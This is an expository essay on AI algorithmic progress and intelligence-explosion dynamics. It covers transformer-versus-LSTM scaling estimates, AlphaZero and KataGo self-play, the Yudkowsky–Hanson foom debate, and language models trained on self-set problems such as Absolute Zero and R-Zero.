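Before transformers, the standard recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads one word at a time and keeps a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each word, learned gates control how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new word to add and how much of the result to use for the next prediction. Anything the network needs from the top of a page has to survive hundreds of these updates. Training is also slow on modern chips, because the network can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth.

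A transformer keeps every earlier word available. For each new word, it scores how relevant each earlier word is and combines information from them in proportion to those scores, a process called attention. In the sentence "The nurse who spoke to the patients was tired", predicting "was" and not "were" depends on the singular subject "nurse". An LSTM has to carry that information through the five words in between, while a transformer can access "nurse" directly. During training the whole text is already known, so a transformer can also process all the words at once. However, the number of comparisons between words grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

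For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on about 23 billion tokens of web text, and trained LSTMs for comparison. The LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later words. They stopped benefiting from more context after roughly 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through all 1,024 tokens of the passage.

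"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is best known for showing that a transformer's prediction error falls smoothly with scale. Ten times the training compute, used efficiently, lowers the error by about 11%. Replacing a recurrent network with a transformer affected the error much more than adjusting the transformer's proportions did. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect.

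### Two estimates of the gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating prediction error to a network's size, training data and publication date. It estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). At this rate, training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. The transformer accounted for a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. By this estimate, most of the improvement came from a steady stream of other ideas.

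Ho and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the total. Their data include no gain of even 10,000-fold, and they noted that some innovations might help only at large scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain, which they date to 2012–2023. They used ablation, removing one improvement from a modern model and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The improvements they tested included changes to how the network marks each word's position and to the optimiser, the rule that sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Most saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so their effects partly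 overlapped.

Adding rough estimates from other papers for improvements the experiments couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small.

These experiments used very small models, and the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. With C as training compute in FLOP, and counting only the error above the minimum that any model must make, the curves are

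transformer error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.39 to match the error of a transformer trained with compute C, so the transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

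The same curves, extended to the budgets of 2023, give a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold |

The second row comes from correcting a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, but researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that training data should grow as fast as model size. The mistake made little difference at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. The first two rows make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings, and both matter more at larger scale.

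The exact figures are uncertain. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller changes the total to between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, writes in an Epoch AI newsletter, *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the analysis extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. He still gives the explanation considerable weight. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because the two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

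### How one switch can look like years of progress

Suppose that developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and never improve their algorithms again. They do spend ten times as much compute on training every two years. The transformer starts with a tenfold advantage, which doubles with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Year | Training compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Apparent efficiency gain |
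|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 2020 | 10 | 200 | 20-fold |
| 2022 | 100 | 4,000 | 40-fold |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80-fold |

Efficiency doubles every two years when each new model is compared with an LSTM, but it does not improve when the comparison is with the 2018 transformer. If compute had stayed at its 2018 level, the gain over the LSTM would have stayed at tenfold.

Real models show the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the apparent efficiency gain for a series of mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

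It is less clear whether the 8-month figure has this problem. Its dataset includes models of many sizes from the years after 2018. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a good statistical method should detect no progress. But the largest models are also mostly the latest, so the effects of scale and time are hard to separate.

### Byrnes's account and the objections to it

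Steven Byrnes concludes from these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that developers have found few large improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer. Byrnes studies brain-like AI, which he expects to replace LLMs, and says he has never trained an LLM. He guesses that all the changes since 2018, apart from the corrected balance of model size and training data, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or around 30% a year.

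He thinks other kinds of progress have also been important, but they work differently. Engineers can make a program run much faster on a particular chip, but only until the chip is fully used. Better data raises test scores. Methods for handling longer texts and new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), let models do new things, and he doesn't think that benefit can be neatly expressed as saved compute.

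As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, or a halving every nine months, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. But Byrnes suggests that the drop might break down as follows:

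- Better data: 8-fold
- Cheaper hardware: 6-fold
- Better learning algorithms: 5-fold
- Better use of the chips: 2.5-fold

On this breakdown, learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year. The four factors are guesses that multiply to 600. They show that his account could be right, but many other breakdowns would fit equally well. Training nanochat on text like GPT-2's would be a simple way to measure how much the data contributed.

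One commenter on the post listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that a single new optimiser halves the compute needed. Gundlach replied that his paper covers only innovations up to the middle of 2023. Byrnes had first allowed for a three- to fivefold gain since the transformer, but raised his guess to tenfold. The same commenter pointed out that large training runs used about 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later years. Better use of the chips therefore probably explains little of the progress.

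Another commenter objected to the categories, arguing that RLVR does save compute, since it lets a small model match a larger one without RLVR, and that much of the new training data comes from better algorithms for generating it. This seems the most important objection for an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers could invent a new training method or produce better data without new chips, so these gains belong in the feedback loop however they are categorized. Byrnes is mainly interested in whether people quickly approach the limit of a given method. He thinks LLMs support the idea that they do, and it forms part of his case for a sudden takeoff with brain-like AI.

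### The estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, found much faster progress than any of these figures. He studied models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that combines ten tests. For each of a series of scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before, to see how fast the compute required fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

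Much of the difference comes from what Scher measured. Ho and colleagues used prediction error and looked only at pretraining. Scher used test scores, which also improve with fine-tuning, RLVR and better data. He also measured how fast others catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier because developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't by itself produce a model more capable than any before.

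Scher's method is also noisy. The yearly gain ranged from about twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another, and some of the lines are based on only a few models. One critic suspected that the result was due to two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them and still got a median gain of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that point. Other criticisms still apply. Newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of question in the tests. Reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer, so part of the computation apparently saved in training is now used to run the model.

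Even the critic agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up. Ho's own best guess for all LLM software is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with the models themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks look broadly similar. Better data and gains that depend on scale could each explain part of the difference, but he isn't sure that together they explain all of it.

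### Why scale-dependent gains can support either side

An intelligence explosion on existing chips would lack the growth in compute that made past improvements so valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, and nearly all of that would still have come from the switch to transformers. The compute needed for a fixed result would then have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7.

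This affects estimates of λ/β, the returns to research, because most of them divide the growth in efficiency by the growth in research effort. If part of the growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, these estimates overstate the returns. The highest estimate for language models in the previous section was 1.89. As a crude correction, multiplying it by 7/13 gives about 1.0, the threshold for an explosion.

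Scale dependence can also make an intelligence explosion more likely. Forethought argues that if AI took over research when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it might find a great many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10^27 FLOP. These improvements would also be easier to recognise, just as even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Past gains came from smaller scales, so low returns in the past would be a weaker guide to the future.

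If the stock of chips is fixed, however, larger scales would not become available once the explosion had started. Scale dependence therefore seems to favour an explosion that starts quickly and levels off early. Whether it starts at all depends on how many improvements remain at the scale already reached, which we can't learn from the history of LLMs.

An idea that helps only in large models may look useless in small ones, so researchers could miss it unless they run expensive large-scale tests. But smaller experiments can sometimes reveal the trend. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's steeper curve in their final experiments, which took three days on eight older chips. A laboratory could look for steep curves in the same way, but it would need larger runs to find out whether they continued.

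This applies mainly to pretraining. Epoch AI points out that the limit may be weaker for progress based on data, so AI might speed up its own progress by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks RLVR probably depends on scale as well, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success, but nobody has measured this properly. Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into software progress, though he doesn't rule it out.

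### Newer networks that learn from text

Several newer designs also change the network but still learn from human text. State-space models, such as Mamba, carry a memory of fixed size through the text, as an LSTM does. Their simpler update rule lets chips process a whole text in parallel during training. Their computation per word also doesn't grow with the length of the text, as a transformer's does, but a fixed memory makes it harder to recall an exact detail from far back. Developers therefore often combine state-space layers with attention. In 2025, Nvidia replaced most of the attention in its Nemotron-H models with Mamba layers and reported similar accuracy to transformers of the same size, with up to three times the speed.

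Recurrent networks have also improved. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck et al., 2025) compared transformers with a modernised LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion weights. The new LSTM did at least as well for the same training compute. The old LSTM's poor scaling therefore came from its particular design and isn't shared by every network that reads with a running memory.

The clearest benefit of these networks for the feedback loop is that they take less compute to run. A threefold speed-up would let a laboratory run three times as many automated researchers on the same chips, equivalent to about one and a half doublings of efficiency. But this gain would come only once, and it would not change the supply of text or the need to train each new model.

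Text diffusion models could change more, because they learn differently from the same text. During training, the program hides random words in a passage, and the network learns to fill them in. To write, the network starts with every word hidden and fills in the text over several rounds. When an ordinary LLM trains on a passage again, it repeats the same exercise of predicting each word from those before it, while a diffusion model gets a new exercise because different words are hidden.

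*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) compared diffusion models with ordinary language models when training text is scarce. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about four passes in ordinary models and about a hundred in diffusion models. With plenty of new text, the ordinary models still learned more from the same compute.

If the result held at the scale of commercial LLMs, the usable supply of human text would grow about 25-fold, and a shortage of it would not hold LLMs back until much later. This is uncertain because the experiments used far smaller datasets. Training on the extra text would take about 25 times as many steps for a model of the same size, so during an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, a shortage of computing power would replace the shortage of text.

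The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence presented in 2025, learns from puzzles instead of text. With only 27 million weights and about a thousand training puzzles, it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Its designers attributed the score to two linked recurrent networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which they modelled loosely on the brain.

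ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, checked this claim. HRM scored 32% on its hidden puzzles. When the auditors replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score fell by only about five percentage points. A loop that feeds the model's answer back in for repeated correction contributed much more to the score. HRM had also trained on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, and the audit found that it gained little from practising on other puzzles, so it had mostly learned those particular tasks.

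The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later in 2025, supports the audit's conclusion. It uses a single network with 7 million weights instead of the two-part design, keeps the repeated correction, and scored 45%. Experiments on systems this small take very little compute, so automated researchers could test an enormous number of variations. But a network that has learned only grid puzzles can't read a paper or write a training program, so it could become part of an intelligence explosion only if some other system had already started one.

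## AlphaZero and learning from self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games. Its network was of a type already common in image recognition, so the important change was where its training data came from. AlphaZero also has a feedback loop that runs without people, because a better player produces better training data, which makes a better player. This looks like a small intelligence explosion, and people have argued since 2017 about whether it is one.

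### How the algorithm works

AlphaZero combines a network with a search program. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate, v, of how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start at random values, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
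2. The search looks ahead from the most promising moves and finds out which of them hold up.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's preferences and its estimates move towards the actual results.

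The method of looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero explores about 800 lines of play before each move. At every point along a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

V + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here V is the average result the search has found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries across all moves, and k is a constant. The search tries moves with a high P early. Each try shrinks the second term, so the search keeps returning to a move only if its V stays high. When the search ends, the share of tries each move received, written π, becomes the improved recommendation.

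Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training reduces:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term is the error in predicting the game's result. The second term, summed over the legal moves, is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match those the search produces.

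Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search tries A first but finds that it lets the opponent capture a large group of stones a few moves ahead. It then tries B, finds no such problem, and uses 700 of its 800 tries on B. Training now pushes the network's probability for B from 10% towards 88%. In similar positions, the network will suggest B immediately, so the search can use its 800 tries on the moves that follow B.

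Each round therefore produces better training data, because the search plays better than the network alone, and a better network makes the search stronger. The results also become more informative, because a win between two good players reveals more about a position than one between players who move at random. The improvement fades when the search no longer finds anything better than the network's first guess, or when the network is too small to learn what the search finds.

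AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, trained in distinct rounds. A new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest weights, so its generation time, in the sense used in the previous models, was close to zero. Its progress still slowed because each update brought a smaller gain.

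### From random moves to superhuman play

Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and until 2015 no program came close to beating a professional. The first AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in expert games (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026) and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It trained for three days by playing millions of games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program needed 48.

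DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days. It matched AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie, after 21 days. By the end, it had surpassed every earlier version. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes this mainly to the new algorithm, which was no longer limited by human knowledge.

To test whether human games would have helped, DeepMind trained a similar network to imitate experts on an online Go server. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the imitator improved faster at first, but the self-taught network overtook it after about 20 hours. The self-taught network was better at predicting who had won the experts' games after about 15 hours, but it never became as good as the imitator at predicting their moves. By the end it could play better than the experts, which strongly suggests that skill does not have to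 be built on human play.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data. The self-taught network also had an endless supply of new games and learned from moves improved by search, and the network trained on human games had neither. A program that began with human games and then switched to self-play might have had the same early lead without ending up weaker.

AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours of training. It passed the shogi champion program Elmo in less than two hours, and took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports a later match of 1,000 games, in which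 AlphaZero, trained for nine hours, won 155 and lost 6.

These times are short mainly because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs and trained the network on another 64. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals about 2.3 years on one. AlphaZero's rapid improvement therefore depended on work that was easy to divide, since thousands of chips can play separate games at once. A single long experiment can't always be split up this way.

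### Why the curve flattens

Graphs of AlphaZero's progress rise steeply and then level off. In chess, it matched Stockfish after 300,000 training steps, and the remaining 400,000 steps made it only moderately stronger by comparison. The vertical axis makes this shape hard to interpret, so the leveling off does not by itself show that self-improvement quickly reaches a limit.

The graphs use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players, D, gives the stronger one's chance of winning:

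chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Elo is a logarithmic scale, so adding the same number of points to a lead always multiplies the odds by the same factor. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 to odds of 100 to 1.

Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how an AlphaZero-style program improved at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. If the chips are fixed, ten times the compute takes ten times as long, and the same progress then looks quite different on the two scales:

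| Training time | Elo gain since day 1 | Odds against the day-1 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 days | 500 | 18 to 1 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |

The player's Elo rating rises more slowly over time, by about 56 points a day until day 10 and then by fewer than 6 a day, while its odds improve faster, by about 1.9 a day at first and by 3.3 a day later. Neither Elo nor odds is a natural measure of how much the program knows, and neither corresponds to A in the growth equation, which measures how much research an AI can do.

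Strong chess players often draw, and experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. AlphaZero didn't lose any of its first 100 games against Stockfish, but its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. Much of the flattening in chess may come from the game leaving less room to win as play improves.

Real ceilings also exist. Jones chose boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and his best networks reached perfect play and stopped improving. Smaller networks levelled off below that, however long they trained. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar limit in Connect Four and Pentago, where networks of each size eventually reached a rating that more training no longer raised. A ceiling can therefore come from the game or the network, and a flattening Elo curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

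### A fixed method, and the people who improved it

AlphaZero's weights changed constantly during training, but its learning method stayed the same. People had chosen the loss, the search formula, the network's design and the number of lines to explore. If DeepMind had reset the weights to random values and started again, the second run would have taken as long as the first. AlphaZero had become the best chess player in the world without learning anything that would help it train a better one, so its loop lacked the improvements in method that Good's loop depends on.

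People later made the method much more efficient. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo, which started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Training ELF took about 74 years of graphics chip (GPU) time, spread over 2,000 chips. KataGo took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over fewer than 30 chips. This was about a 50-fold reduction, or between five and six doublings of efficiency.

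One change varied the length of the search from turn to turn. A longer search gives the network better moves to copy but leaves time for fewer games, and each game has only one result to learn from. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and learned moves only from the thorough searches. Another change trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If KataGo lost because it had misjudged one corner, it could learn which corner, whereas AlphaZero would have learned only that it had lost.

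The size of the saving depends on which system KataGo is compared with. ELF may have been an inefficient replication, and Wu claims only that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project with the same aim. Some of the gain also came from knowledge about Go. For example, predicting who owns each point makes no sense in chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which tries to make self-play more efficient, also warns that the best way to divide compute in Go may not be the best in chess. Still, even a tenfold gain is more than three doublings of efficiency, and researchers achieved it within about two years of AlphaGo Zero.

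Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute for search during play to reach the same strength. This would also matter to an automated research workforce, because training happens once, while search happens every time the program is used. A laboratory that used ten times as much compute for training could run about 15 times as many copies of equal strength on the same chips. Search can't be reduced further once the program plays without looking ahead. The ratio comes from one game on small boards and may differ elsewhere.

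The study also shows how little compute experiments in this paradigm can need. Jones trained about 200 networks in 500 GPU-hours. A single consumer graphics card could train a network to play perfectly on a nine-by-nine board in less than three hours, and results on small boards predicted how much compute larger ones would need. Although the compute needed rose sevenfold with each increase in board size, researchers could learn about large training runs from small ones, as an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require.

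### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

In 2008, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI might "foom", meaning that a single system could improve so suddenly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was likely. Hanson expected progress to come gradually from many firms, because he thought useful AI would need a lot of specialised knowledge and many separate components.

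Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. DeepMind had built a stronger player by discarding all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. The program was simpler than its predecessor, using one network instead of two, and it came from one laboratory rather than a market in components. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. No AI had designed a better AI in that time, so Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains were possible even without recursive self-improvement.

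He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. But people had also known the complete rules and had still needed centuries. Anyone who expected slow progress elsewhere would now have to assume that the real world contains vital facts that are hard to learn even for an AI that thinks very fast.

Hanson replied that he had never denied rapid progress on narrow tasks. The dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer science had produced many simple tools with superhuman ability, such as programs for sorting lists, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another. Software for complicated problems usually combines many such tools, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination. A new tool was therefore little evidence of how many more a general AI would need.

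Hanson seems right that one game couldn't settle the question of breadth. But his reply gave too little weight to the fact that, within Go, a single tool had replaced a complicated combination of tools and performed better. One participant in the online discussion suggested a fair test: whether AI systems would keep becoming more capable over the years without becoming more complex.

LLMs have since provided evidence for both sides. A fairly simple architecture can now write programs, summarise legal documents and solve chemistry problems, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Yet LLMs get most of their breadth from text in which people recorded what they knew, and Hanson considered this accumulated knowledge essential. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was surprised by how little complexity general ability required. He added that AI might therefore reach and even pass human level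 in some respects without a foom, and could stay there for a while.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of large, sudden innovations that greatly improved performance could change his mind. The transformer may be one, although its advantage over older networks grew gradually with scale. Jones looked for sudden jumps in Hex that might indicate a key insight and found none. But progress that is smooth as compute increases can still happen quickly. AlphaZero's rating rose fairly smoothly from random play to beyond Stockfish within hours.

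Yudkowsky suggested that others couldn't simply build their own AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. Less than two years later, Wu had KataGo, a superhuman program that needed neither. DeepMind's lead was short, but it had published its method, and a laboratory that kept its method secret might stay ahead for longer.

### What Go has and AI research lacks

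Steven Byrnes later used AlphaZero as an analogy for how quickly a brain-like AI might improve. Such analogies work better when the new task shares the features that made self-play possible.

A Go program has the exact rules of the game, so it can work out the consequences of any move without error. In AI research, nobody can reliably calculate the effect of a new learning rule, so researchers run experiments. Practice games in Go also take very little computation. KataGo played 4.2 million games in its main run, about two and a half every second. If an AI researcher needed one chip for one hour per experiment, 4.2 million experiments would take nearly 480 chip-years, over 300 times the chip time of KataGo's entire training, and many useful experiments need far more than one chip-hour.

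Every finished game of Go also has a clear winner, even when both players move at random, so a system that knows nothing about the game gets a useful signal from its first game. Random attempts at writing a training program would almost all fail in the same way, so the system would have nothing to learn from. This is a strong reason to expect the first AI systems that do research to begin with human knowledge, even if a later system could do without it. Finally, self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, and research has no obvious equivalent.

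Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, are easy to measure, which makes them more like a game. Researchers have also begun to let language models set their own problems and check the answers by running code. Self-play could therefore speed up some parts of AI research long before it could replace the judgement needed to choose research directions.

Even in Go, a program with a superhuman rating can have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which by then had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as in Wu's original run. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. It did so by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, such as one in which a large ring of KataGo's stones looked safe but was about to be captured. The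 second program would lose to an ordinary amateur. Human experts learned the method and could use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

An amateur can therefore beat the attacker, the attacker can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat any amateur who doesn't know the trick. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent must be even stronger. Millions of games of self-play didn't expose the weakness, because neither side had learned to create the dangerous positions. Extra training against the attack didn't fully remove the weakness.

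The same could happen to AI systems that improve by competing with or testing one another. If they all misjudged the same kind of experiment, their measured performance could keep rising while each generation passed the error on to the next. In Go, the final position eventually exposes the mistake, but in research it might not become clear until someone had trained a large and expensive model based on the flawed idea.

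## Absolute Zero and language models that set their own problems

AlphaZero needed no human games, but it started from random weights and a set of rules, and AI research has no such rules. A less radical way past the limits of human text is to keep the pretrained LLM and replace human material only in the later stages of training. The model would practise on problems it sets itself, and a program would check its answers. If this kept working over many rounds, LLMs could outgrow human text without a new paradigm built from scratch.

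### How RLVR works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer but not its reasoning. The aim of training is to maximise

J = the average of r(y, y*) over all problems and attempts

where y is the model's answer, y* is the correct one, and r is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt with the others:

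advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RLVR therefore depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, a fixed collection of problems becomes too easy, and people have to find harder ones with known answers.

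### One model as teacher and student

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single LLM writes programming tasks and also solves them, so it doesn't need an existing collection of tasks. Every task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output.

Take a program that doubles a number and adds three, so that an input of 5 gives 13. The system can turn it into three types of task:

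- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 5, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on pairs the model hasn't seen.

Python rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also checks the answers. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution, and its reward for setting a task depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

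reward for setting a task = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns a reward of 0.875, and a task solved four times earns 0.5. The rule keeps practice at the edge of the model's ability, but it also rewards tasks that are hard for no useful reason.

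The loop began with one program, which returns its input unchanged. For each new task after that, the model received a few of its own earlier tasks and had to propose something different.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on several open models. The scores below average the results on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, with equal weight for each subject:

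| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7B coding model beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although that model had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The 7B model's mathematics score rose by 15 points even though it had practised only on programs.

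The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and a network without that pretraining couldn't have written a valid program. The weakest starting model also gained the least. Some of the improvement may come from the base model learning to answer questions properly. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from human-made examples, scored 46.7 on the same tests, compared with 46.8 for the model trained on self-set tasks.

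Learning to set better tasks contributed fairly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7B model only to solve tasks, not to set them, it still reached 45.4. So about 5.6 points of the 7-point gain came from practice on programs that a pretrained LLM could already write.

Absolute Zero doesn't affect how soon AI can do AI research, because it needs an existing LLM to start from. It could still raise the limit on how capable AI becomes, if the gains continued.

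### What happens over many rounds

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. It uses two copies of an LLM, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2 × |s − ½|, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is therefore highest when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one.

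After three rounds, a model with 4 billion weights had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. Its average score was 49.9, nearly matching the 50.6 of the same model trained on human-labelled problems. Its score dropped in the fourth round, while the score of a model with 0.6 billion weights began to fall after the first.

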